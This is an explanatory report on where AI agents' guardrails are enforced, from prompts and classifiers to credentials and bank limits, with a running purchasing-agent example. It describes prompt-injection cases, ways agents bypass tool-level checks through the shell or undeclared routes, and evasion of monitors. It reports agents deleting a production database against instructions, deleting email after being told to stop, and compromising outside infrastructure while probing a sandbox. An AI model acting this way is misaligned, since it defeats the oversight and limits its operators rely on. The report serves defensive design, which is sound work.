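# Where an AI agent's guardrails are enforced: prompts, model wrappers, policy services, credentials and venues

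## How an agent's action reaches the world, and what a guardrail claim says about it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can cause actions such as making a payment, sending an email or deleting a file. The model itself only takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word. A developer has to build the program that turns the resulting text into actions. Companies that sell such programs often make guardrail claims, which are promises that the agent will not, or cannot, do a certain thing or exceed a certain amount. A typical guardrail claim is "Our agent cannot delete customer data."

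A claim that an agent "cannot" do something may refer to a sentence in the model's instructions, a filter in the agent's program, a separate program that approves each action, a key with restricted powers, or a limit at the bank or database that carries out the action. Each of these is a layer, a place on the path from prompt to effect where a rule can apply. The choice of layer matters. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a production database although its instructions clearly told it to make no changes. Baracaldo concludes that the developers had relied on an instruction to the model where they needed an access-control rule.

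### One purchase, from prompt to payment

Suppose a small company gives an agent access to an account holding $20,000 and sets one rule: spend at most $500 a day. On Tuesday morning an employee asks the agent to buy printer toner for $180.

The agent's program first assembles the prompt, the text that the model will read, from the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and the results of earlier steps, such as the text of a supplier's web page. If the $500 rule is among the instructions, it is a prompt-level instruction and reaches the model in the same form as everything else. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study that treats coding agents as operating systems, notes that instructions, requests, tool results and file contents all reach one model, which cannot tell them apart. Guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection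 is not SQL injection*, says that current models do not "enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt". Attackers exploit this by prompt injection, placing text in a web page, email or file so that the model takes it for an instruction. The toner supplier's page might contain the sentence "new customers must first send a $2,000 deposit". Developers can make the attack somewhat harder by marking such text as data, according to Microsoft research reported in Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*.

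The model then writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments. Here the operation is "pay", and the arguments are $180 and the supplier's account number. No money has moved yet. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) call the line between the model's decision and the event the "execution boundary" and say that enforcement is possible only there. Anything earlier can only influence what the model writes.

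Next the agent's program parses the tool call and looks up the code that handles "pay". At this step a developer can add a model wrapper, which is code or a second model that runs as part of the agent's program and checks inputs, outputs or tool calls. The program may also send the call to a policy service, a separate program that allows or refuses each call under written rules. Baracaldo describes the usual division of labour, which is older than language models. An enforcement point intercepts the request, a decision point checks it against the stored policies and grants or denies it, and the enforcement point carries out the decision.

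If the call isn't blocked, the payment code attaches a credential, the key or token that proves to the bank what its holder may do. The bank receives only a request with a valid key, not the prompt or the model's reasoning, and it carries out the payment. The bank is the venue, the system where the action takes effect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of approval and cancel controls in agent software, defines an action as executed at its commit point, after which the tool can no longer revoke it on its own. A rule can prevent a payment only if it is enforced before that point.

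The $500 rule could stand at any of these layers, and it would reach a different set of requests at each.

| Layer | Form of the $500 rule | What the rule reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A sentence in the standing instructions | The model's choice of words |
| Model wrapper | Code that adds up the day's payments | Tool calls that pass through this code |
| Policy service | A written rule in a separate program | Tool calls that the agent's program sends to it |
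| Credential | A key that works for $500 a day | Requests that carry this key |
| Venue | A daily limit on the account | Every request on the account, whichever key it carries |

### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a test for components of this kind since 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and any of them might write a hostile program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's solution, the reference monitor. The monitor checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. The list is like a grid with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

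The panel required any mechanism that implements the idea to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If somebody can alter the mechanism, its answers can't be trusted. Any programs exempt from the check become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard. Unless people can establish that the mechanism works in all cases, they have no basis for certifying the system as secure.

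Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple form of reference monitoring. But to read or write external data, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not always run. GCOS III as a whole did not meet the requirements for a monitor either, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

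A rule in a prompt does worse, satisfying none of Anderson's three criteria as Li and colleagues read them. In the purchasing agent, nothing forces the model to check the $500 rule before it writes "pay". Other text in the same prompt can override the rule. Nobody can inspect a model with billions of parameters and establish that it will apply the rule every time.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder stated the "always invoked" requirement as the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant this to cover startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also saw that permissions themselves need protection. Whether a user called O'Hara can get at a file depends on whether he has access, whether he can change the list of those who have access, and whether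 he can change who may change that list. Similarly, if the $500 limit is stored in a settings file that the agent's own file tool can edit, the agent can change the limit.

Agent controls most easily fall short on complete mediation, because agents usually have several ways to reach the same effect. In experiments on three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), Li and colleagues found that the access checks were inside individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused went through the shell, which runs arbitrary commands. Similarly, a $500 limit checked inside "pay" doesn't stop the agent from filling in a supplier's checkout form with a browser tool. *Kairos* (2026) identifies a related gap in monitors placed where the program dispatches tool calls, which cover only the actions that the agent declares. For example, "run this script" is one declared action, whatever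 the script does.

An agent described as "paused" for human approval can still take other actions. Khan tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, five of which can pause for a human decision before an action. In all five, the pause held back only the action under review, and another action from the same step could go ahead. For example, an agent could complete one purchase while a manager was still reviewing another. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs when Khan tested live models on the unmodified software. It did not happen on more natural customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in everyday use.

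One way to close such gaps is to block every route that bypasses the guardrail. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a design that places a broker between the agent and a company's cloud systems, where every path that can change those systems accepts only the broker's credential. In the toner example, the bank would accept only the policy service's key, so it would reject a request from an agent that went around the policy service.

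### What "deterministic" leaves open

Much current advice on agents recommends deterministic controls. Computer Weekly attributes such advice to the NCSC, along with the principle that a model should have no more privileges than the party it is dealing with. The term "deterministic" is helpful, but strictly it means only that the check is repeatable. People tend to assume it also means that every request goes through the check and that the rule is right.

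A deterministic check always gives the same answer for the same request and the same recorded state. Under a daily spending limit, such a check can pass a $300 order in the morning and reject an identical one in the afternoon because the day's total has grown. If two $300 orders arrive together and the program compares both with a total of zero before it records either, both will pass, even if together they exceed the limit. The usual remedy is to deduct the amount as part of the check. In *Agenra* (2026), a formally verified program does this and deducts from the quota before the tool runs.

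A deterministic check can still miss requests. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a deterministic monitor keeps an agent's actions within a written contract, whatever the model proposes. The proof assumes that the monitor intercepts the relevant effects and that the software correctly translates each one into the event the monitor examines. It therefore does not cover a payment made by an unmonitored route.

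Conversely, a control may be able to block an action but rely on a judgment that can err or vary. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the core of the operating system, and holds each one until it has a decision, so a refused operation never takes effect. But when a preset profile does not determine the answer, a language model decides whether the operation is necessary and safe. The system stores each decision for the rest of the run and can extend an approval from one resource to everything beneath a parent resource. This makes later decisions consistent, but one mistaken approval can then cover many resources. Saltzer and Schroeder had already advised scepticism about designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

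A guardrail can also fail because its rule is incomplete, even when a program enforces that rule correctly. Lee and Lee tested data-protection duties in the exchange of trade documents. When only the prompt stated the duty, protected fields reached the model in 105 of 105 cases; when a program applied it to the tool call, they reached the model in none of 105. But values outside the fields named in the rule still got through in 7 of 7 cases. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults addresses this kind of error by listing what is permitted and refusing everything else. A mistake in a list of permissions usually causes a refusal that someone notices, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets things through unnoticed.

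The $500 rule has similar holes. An agent can spend $500 at 11:55 p.m. and another $500 at 12:05 a.m. It can also send $499 to a fraudster every day without breaking the rule. Human approval shifts the problem to the reviewer, because Agenra's program checks that an approval exists but not whether the reviewer's judgment was sound. Kairos raises a harder problem, which is that whether an action is authorised often depends on where the request came from and on intentions that nobody could specify in advance. A monitor that can answer only yes or no will therefore refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

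### Rates, bounds and the wording of a claim

Evidence about guardrails is either a rate, which measures how often an agent breaks a rule, or a bound, which is the most that can happen even when everything before it fails.

Lee and Lee cite measurements of how often agents used tools without authorisation. The rate was 48.5% to 68.5% when only a prompt restrained the agents, and 4% to 37% when the prompt also listed the permitted tools. It was 0% when an intermediary program filtered the list of tools before the agent received it. The 0% is also a measured rate, but it has an explanation that does not depend on the model's good behaviour, because the filter kept unauthorised tools off the list the agent received.

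Reducing how often an agent causes harm is useful. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lee and Lee cite the incident report's finding that the program and system prompt used in production can cut the measured propensity to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. They add that such controls lower a rate. Even a hundredfold reduction does not limit the damage in a run where the agent still compromises infrastructure. Failed attacks don't show that the damage is limited either. Anderson's panel considered "tiger teams", whose job was to try to break into computers, and concluded that when such a team fails, the security of the system is unknown.

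The $20,000 balance is a bound on the purchasing agent's spending, provided the bank allows no overdraft. A working daily limit on the account would be a much tighter bound. Bounds are especially important because prompt injection may never be fully eliminated, according to government specialists cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. They advise defenders to work on reducing its impact.

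"The agent is instructed not to spend more than $500 a day" is a statement about the prompt. Anyone who can read the prompt can confirm it, and it remains true even if the agent spends $5,000 in a day. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance by specialists at Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a security training body, who write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden".

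"The agent will not spend more than $500 a day" is a prediction. Test results and a good record can support the claim that the agent will rarely exceed the limit under conditions like those of the tests. New models, longer tasks or a hostile web page may change those conditions.

"The agent cannot spend more than $500 a day" is a claim about the system around the model. It means that some component refuses the excess payment, that the agent has no other route to the money, and that the agent cannot alter the component or its limit. Anyone who makes this claim should be able to name the component. A more specific version is "The bank declines any payment that would take the day's total on this account above $500, whichever key the request carries", which a customer can check with the bank.

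## Prompts: rules the model is asked to follow

The quickest way to restrict an agent is to put the rule in the model's prompt. A developer can add "Never spend more than $500 a day" to the purchasing agent's system prompt, its standing instructions, without changing any code. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement because it amounts to asking the model to comply. She says it is popular because it is easy. Developers can try to enforce any rule this way, even a vague one.

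### How a written rule changes the model's output

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential function is always positive, so no token ever gets a probability of exactly zero.

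Putting the $500 rule in the prompt changes the scores, making the tokens that begin a $2,000 payment less likely and the tokens that begin a refusal more likely. But the scores also depend on the rest of the prompt, including the employee's request and the supplier's web page, and on what the model learned in training.

Even a small remaining chance of breaking a rule adds up for an agent that works all day. If the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the rule on each purchase, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 purchases is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

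Some developers set the model to pick the most probable token every time, which makes its output nearly repeatable. This doesn't turn the rule into a check on payments, because the most probable token may still be the start of a forbidden payment, and a slightly different prompt can change which token is most probable.

An agent can break its rules without being attacked. Baracaldo cites research in which a harmless error, such as a missing file, led agents to take unauthorised actions, including bypassing access controls. A rule can also drop out of the prompt. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, a developer's account of building his own assistant, points out that a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation grows too long, the agent's program may compress the earlier parts, which may include the rule. The model may also treat a later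 remark by the user as contradicting the rule.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

AI companies have tried to make written rules more reliable by training models to give some instructions priority over others. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) credits the idea to Wallace and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that a model should settle conflicts between instructions according to how far the system's designer trusts their sources. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the usual order as

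system prompt ≻ user ≻ conversation history ≻ tool result,

where ≻ means "takes precedence over". In the toner example, the $500 rule is in the system prompt, the employee is the user, and the supplier's web page is a tool result. The page's demand for a $2,000 deposit has the lowest rank, so a well-trained model should ignore it.

To follow the higher-ranked of two conflicting instructions, the model has to recognise that a passage contains an instruction, track where the passage came from, notice the conflict, and then act on the instruction with the higher rank. It can go wrong at any of these steps.

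Instructions can be hard to recognise because whether a message is an instruction depends on what else is in the prompt. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* formalises this by giving each message two components that depend on context, an instruction component (the behaviour it calls for) and a data component (content to process without acting on it). In the paper's example, the system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and the agent receives the same email in two scenarios. The email amounts to a request to share the details in only one of them.

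An emailed invoice might end "please pay $180 by Friday". That sentence is information if the employee has asked the agent for a summary of the morning's mail, but it is close to an instruction if the employee has asked the agent to deal with outstanding invoices. In the second case, the agent is supposed to act on it, so a developer can't just tell the model to ignore every request that arrives by email.

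*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one way to train for this. The researchers had another model rewrite half of the user prompts in their training data so that they conflicted with the system prompt. They then rewarded the model they were training for responding correctly, which meant rejecting the conflicting part of a request and helping with the rest. If asked to "buy the $180 toner and the $2,000 printer", the purchasing agent should buy the toner and decline to buy the printer.

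Training of this kind has produced large improvements. Training on *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset from OpenAI, raised a model's robustness on tests of instruction ranking from 84.1% to 94.1% and cut unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%.

Models handle conflicting instructions much worse when the instructions come from many sources with different levels of authority. They learn a small, fixed set of levels during training, usually fewer than five. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* tested 13 models on conflicts with many more levels, and the best scored 42.7%, although models score above 99% on tests with only two. A company's agent could easily face such conflicts, since the finance director, a department head, an employee and another company's agent might all give it instructions about the same purchase.

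The ranking can also fail when there are few levels. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) found that a model can internally give too much weight to a user's unsafe request and follow it despite a system prompt meant to forbid it.

### The missing boundary between instructions and data

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that models have no firm boundary between instructions and data. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. His argument is about how models work, so it does not depend on any particular test score.

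Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to a database. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL into a web form, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database as part of a command. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command.

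David C argues that no equivalent remedy exists for language models, because they have no separate channels for commands and data. In his example, a recruitment tool asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains a hidden sentence telling the model to approve the candidate. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give it less authority, or try to detect the hidden sentence. He regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between commands and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

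He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its powers. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary one, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. If the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

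The argument explains why there is no guarantee, but not how often attacks succeed. A model trained on instruction ranking might resist nearly all of them in practice. Even so, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC advised organisations in interim guidance in August 2026 not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because attackers can bypass them and they may not be enough where the risks are higher.

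### An experiment with forbidden tools

The figures that Lee and Lee cite on unauthorised tool use come from an experiment in Uppala's *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026). The experiment is a useful test of prompts because it compares the same models on the same tasks with no rule, with a written rule, and with the forbidden tools removed.

Uppala collected descriptions of 507 tools from real services such as Stripe and GitHub and wrote 200 tasks designed to tempt an agent into using a tool outside its role, such as an analytics agent issuing a refund. Some tasks stated the forbidden request openly, some only implied it, some included a claim of special authority, and some began with an innocent request. The model saw between 71 and 182 tools at a time.

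The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the model saw all the tools and received no guidance about which it could use. In the second, it saw the same tools, but the system prompt named the permitted ones and forbade the rest. In the third, a proxy (a program between the agent and its tools) removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it. Uppala measured the share of the 200 tasks in which each model chose a forbidden tool.

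| Model | No rule | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Uppala's description of the experiment makes clear that the models that chose forbidden tools 48.5% to 68.5% of the time had no rule to follow. With a written rule, the range was 4.0% to 37.0%. Lee and Lee describe the higher range as the result of "prompt-only control", and Uppala's abstract gives the same impression by saying that the models had been told not to use those tools.

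After the correction, prompts appear more effective. The written list cut violations by about 94% for Llama and 83% for Claude Haiku, but by only 24% for Qwen. When a task only implied the forbidden operation, Qwen chose a forbidden tool 58% of the time with the list and 52% without it, a difference of three tasks out of 50. Claude Haiku had most trouble with requests that claimed special authority, choosing a forbidden tool in 96% of them with no rule and 22% with the list.

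Uppala required the models to call a tool every time, which probably raises the rates because they could not decline. In a further experiment, Uppala let the models make no call and gave them 100 requests that they could not satisfy with permitted tools. When only the prompt restrained them, Claude Haiku made no call in 99% of these cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. These requests differed from the earlier ones, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a real agent running on Claude Haiku would break the rule less than 11.5% of the time.

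Uppala tested only three fairly small models, with one wording of the rule, on tasks written to provoke violations. The results are therefore a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026 or to everyday work. They do show that a written rule can work very differently in different models, so a company that changes its model can't assume the old violation rate still applies.

The 0% in the last column doesn't depend on the sample, because if a model names a hidden tool anyway, the proxy checks the call again and refuses it. Uppala assumes that the proxy's list of tools is sound and that nobody has forged the agent's proof of identity.

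Removing tools doesn't limit how the agent uses the ones that remain. The purchasing agent needs "pay" to do its job, so the proxy would leave "pay" on the list, and the agent could still use it to send $2,000. Hiding tools also does little to protect information that a permitted tool returns. In Lee and Lee's tests, agents leaked protected information in 56 of 219 adversarial trials when only a prompt forbade it and in 54 of 219 when a filter hid tools from them.

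### How many products rely on written rules

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. The products had 14 policy layers, or ways for a person to write rules for an agent, and 5 of these relied on the model's own compliance to enforce the rules. The paper's examples include CLAUDE.md, a text file of instructions for the coding agent Claude Code, and the rules files of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. None of the 13 academic proposals for writing rules relied on compliance alone.

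The count of five is approximate. Wang and colleagues name only four examples, and two of them, the coding agent Devin's planning instructions and the instructions embedded in "skills", are missing from their table classifying the 14 layers. They worked from public documents, so they may have missed safeguards that a product's maker doesn't describe. One researcher classified most of the material, and another did spot checks.

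Users like files such as CLAUDE.md because they can write them in ordinary language. Stronger mechanisms usually require a configuration file, a specialised policy language or administrator rights. Wang and colleagues conclude that "end users inherit the lowest-reliability enforcement by default". This is broadly right for rules in ordinary language, but ordinary code enforces two of the four layers they list as writable by end users: Claude Code's list of blocked commands and a set of permission flags in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. A user can therefore block a named command fairly easily, but will find it much harder to get reliable enforcement of a rule such as "don't touch anything that customers depend on".

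Software might bridge this gap by translating a user's sentence into a formal rule, but the translation can be incomplete. Wang and colleagues cite a system called AgentSpec, whose automatic rule generator produced about 71% of the necessary constraints. A user who relied on it would need to check the rules, which takes some of the expertise the translation was supposed to replace.

### The Replit and OpenClaw deletions

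The database deletion that Baracaldo discusses happened in July 2025. A coding agent from Replit, a company whose service lets people build software by describing it, deleted an application's live production database despite the instruction to make no changes.

Wang and colleagues trace the incident to the configuration of the agent's sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in. The sandbox allowed the agent to write to production resources, although its development work should not have required changes to live data. These permissions contradicted the instruction, and only the permissions determined what the database would accept.

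With a more emphatic instruction, the agent could still have deleted the database. Under the kind of access-control rule Baracaldo recommends, the database would survive even if a development agent made the same mistake.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, had a similar problem with OpenClaw, an agent that can act on a person's own accounts. According to Lambert, the agent began deleting her emails in bulk and continued after she explicitly told it to stop. The agent evidently had the power to delete mail, and no other component held the deletions for her approval.

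When a user types "stop" into a conversation with an agent, it is another message for the model to read, although people tend to think of it as a switch. Lambert doesn't establish why Yue's agent carried on after being told to stop, but a stop control that works regardless of the reason has to act outside the model. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC advised organisations in August to make sure they can halt an agent at once, if necessary by cutting off its network access and its connection to the model.

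OpenClaw has stronger controls than the prompt. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, it is one of the products that use ordinary code to enforce lists of permitted and forbidden tools, and one of only two that let people narrow an agent's permissions after widening them. A user who wanted help sorting mail could have withheld the delete tool. But then the agent couldn't have deleted junk mail either, which may be why people grant broad permissions and add a cautious instruction instead.

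In Lambert's assistant, a tool call that would change anything waits until he confirms it. He believes this kind of control would have prevented both the OpenClaw incident and a coding agent's deletion of another company's database in April 2026. It would at least have stopped the model from deleting anything without a person's approval, which Yue's typed instruction failed to do.

### What prompts do well

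A prompt can express rules that no fixed check can. Wang and colleagues give the example of deciding whether it is safe to delete all temporary files in a project folder. The answer depends on how the person works and what the files are for, and a list of forbidden commands doesn't include that information. Similarly, "choose a supplier we would be comfortable recommending" is a sensible instruction for a purchasing agent, but nobody could write it as a limit on an account.

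Baracaldo makes the same point about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users and agree with them. Researchers are still working out what it consists of, and no deterministic mechanism prevents it. Her scheme for matching rules to enforcement assigns rules against such behavior to methods that work only some of the time. She also accepts putting a precise rule in the prompt to guide the agent's plans, as long as something else enforces it. If the prompt states the $500 limit, the purchasing agent can look for cheaper toner instead of repeatedly attempting payments that the bank will decline.

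Prompts may also greatly reduce bad behaviour. The best-known figure is the hundredfold reduction OpenAI reported in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident. The agents in that incident had been working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI then built an evaluation of how often a model working on these tasks compromises infrastructure outside them.

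The reduction can't be attributed to the prompt alone, because OpenAI switched to the system prompt and the surrounding program from its products together, and the program may account for much of the effect. The baseline model also had instructions, in the lighter, more generic prompts that OpenAI uses when evaluating research models. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and isn't consistent about the setting, naming ChatGPT's program in one passage and that of Codex, its coding agent, in another. Both passages give a ratio without the underlying rates. A hundredfold reduction could be a fall from 20% to 0.2%, which would leave about two violations in 1,000 runs, or from 1% to 0.01%, which would probably leave none.

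The rate also depends on the task. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the unauthorised message board they set up during the incident. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked. A prompt that keeps an agent within bounds on short, solvable tasks may therefore be less effective on a long task that the agent can't complete by permitted means.

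## Model wrappers: filters and checks in the agent's own program

A developer who doesn't want to rely on the model following its instructions can add a check to the program that runs the model. In the purchasing agent, this model wrapper would run after the model writes "pay $2,000" and before the payment code contacts the bank. The wrapper can have a second model judge whether the payment looks acceptable, or use ordinary code to compare the payment with a fixed rule. The second model will sometimes be wrong, at a rate researchers can measure. Ordinary code gives the same answer every time, but the agent may be able to make the payment without running it.

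### Models that judge text and actions

Content classifiers read the text that enters or leaves a model and block certain subjects. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, screen conversations for help with making biological and other weapons. Guard models are language models that apply a safety policy, and developers can use them on tool calls as well as conversation. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues tested several guard models on coding agents' commands. The models included OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy supplied by the developer, and Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed list of harms. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a built-in classifier approves or blocks commands that the user would otherwise have to approve.

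A classifier typically gives each action a score s for how dangerous it appears, and the program blocks the action if s ≥ t, where t is the threshold. Two rates describe how well this works:

miss rate = dangerous actions allowed / all dangerous actions

false-alarm rate = harmless actions blocked / all harmless actions

Lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous actions and more harmless ones, so the miss rate falls and the false-alarm rate rises. Both rates can be zero only if every dangerous action scores higher than every harmless one.

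Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for the trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing dangerous ones. Auto mode sets its blocking threshold partly through the wording of its instructions. A quick first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together would have blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

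If 10 of an agent's next 10,000 actions are dangerous, then at the rates for real sessions, the first stage alone would stop about 9 of them and block about 850 harmless actions. With both stages, the classifier would stop about 8 and block about 40 harmless actions. Most developers would accept that trade-off, although the extra dangerous action that gets through could delete a production database.

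The 17% figure comes from about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

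### What the classifier reads

Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from using them to sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and leaving out the results keeps most hostile text away from it. In the toner example, the classifier would receive the user's request for $180 of toner and the agent's proposed payment of $2,000, but not the supplier's page with the deposit demand. It could block the payment because the amounts don't match.

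This design partly answers an objection in *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which describes an agent that Vardanyan's company, FillApp, runs commercially. He argues that a classifier that scans web content for attacks reads the same hostile text as the agent, so the text may deceive both. Auto mode does have such a scanner, which adds a warning when a tool result looks like an attack, but its action classifier doesn't see tool results. The disadvantage is that the action classifier can't always tell where an argument came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier has no way to check whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

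The classifier's decision also depends on who appears to have made the request. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every tested call when the instruction was in the user's message. This makes sense for a tool meant to stop an agent from exceeding its user's wishes, but it is less helpful to a company that wants to limit its own employees. If an employee types "pay the supplier $2,000", the classifier may treat the message as authorisation, even if the finance department would object. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard deny" rules for actions that an organisation never wants approved, even at a user's request. The classifier must still recognise when an action falls under such a rule.

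### Error rates depend on the test

Published miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Attacks designed to defeat the classifier, after improvements | Not given | 7% | Anthropic |
| Dangerous commands inserted into a coding study | 1,053 | 11% | Anthropic |
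| Dangerous actions from real sessions | 52 | 17% | Anthropic |
| Actions taken after ambiguous requests | 142 | 81% | besthub.dev |

The coding study compared the classifier with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped only 6 of the commands that auto mode allowed. However, the testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product.

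besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test on four kinds of system maintenance, such as deleting old branches of a project or restarting a service. The researchers varied how specific each request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. Many of the requests were deliberately ambiguous, and another Claude model, with some human verification, labelled which actions were dangerous.

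The classifier's errors explain only part of that result. Auto mode lets some actions through without running the classifier, including edits to files inside the project folder, on the reasoning that users can review and undo them. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, so a better one would not have caught them. The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that did reach it.

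Attackers have evaded filters of this kind, including some hardened against attack. The 7% in the table comes from attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. The figure was 12% before Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting.

A low attack success rate doesn't necessarily show that the filter works. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But with auto mode off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. The models resisted almost all of these attacks without the classifier, so the test provides little evidence of what the classifier added.

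### Judging a command before knowing its effects

The text of a command may not reveal what it will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of "make clean", a common command for removing files left over from building a program. A separate file in the project determines what it deletes, so it may delete temporary files in one project and the source code and its entire history in another. An approver that reads only the command cannot tell which will happen.

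To test this, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a protected file. Each was paired with a task that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. Across six existing systems, including guard models, a rule checker and auto mode, harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks. The auto mode tested used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its results may differ from those of Anthropic's version.

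Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs the command before deciding whether to approve it. It then gives a second model a report of the files changed and the network connections attempted. If that model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of their harmless counterparts.

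A trial run works only for actions that the program can undo. Caper switches off outside network access because restoring a snapshot can't recall data that has left the computer. Similarly, a purchasing agent can't test whether a payment is safe by sending it to the bank.

### Checks in ordinary code

Ordinary code suits rules with exact answers. An argument check can refuse any call to "pay" above a certain amount. A tool allowlist names the tools the agent may use, and the program rejects calls to any others. Some agents also support hooks, which are pieces of code that the agent's program runs at fixed points. A hook that runs just before a tool call can apply a simple rule or consult a model to decide whether to refuse the call. For instance, Wu and colleagues ran Caper as a Claude Code hook.

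In Vardanyan's browser agent, such a check can use details the model might overlook. The agent's program gives the model a text version of each web page, based on the description browsers prepare for screen readers. Each item has a number, a role and a label, such as 39, button, "Place order". To click that button, the model writes a tool call containing the number 39, and the program looks up the matching element on the page.

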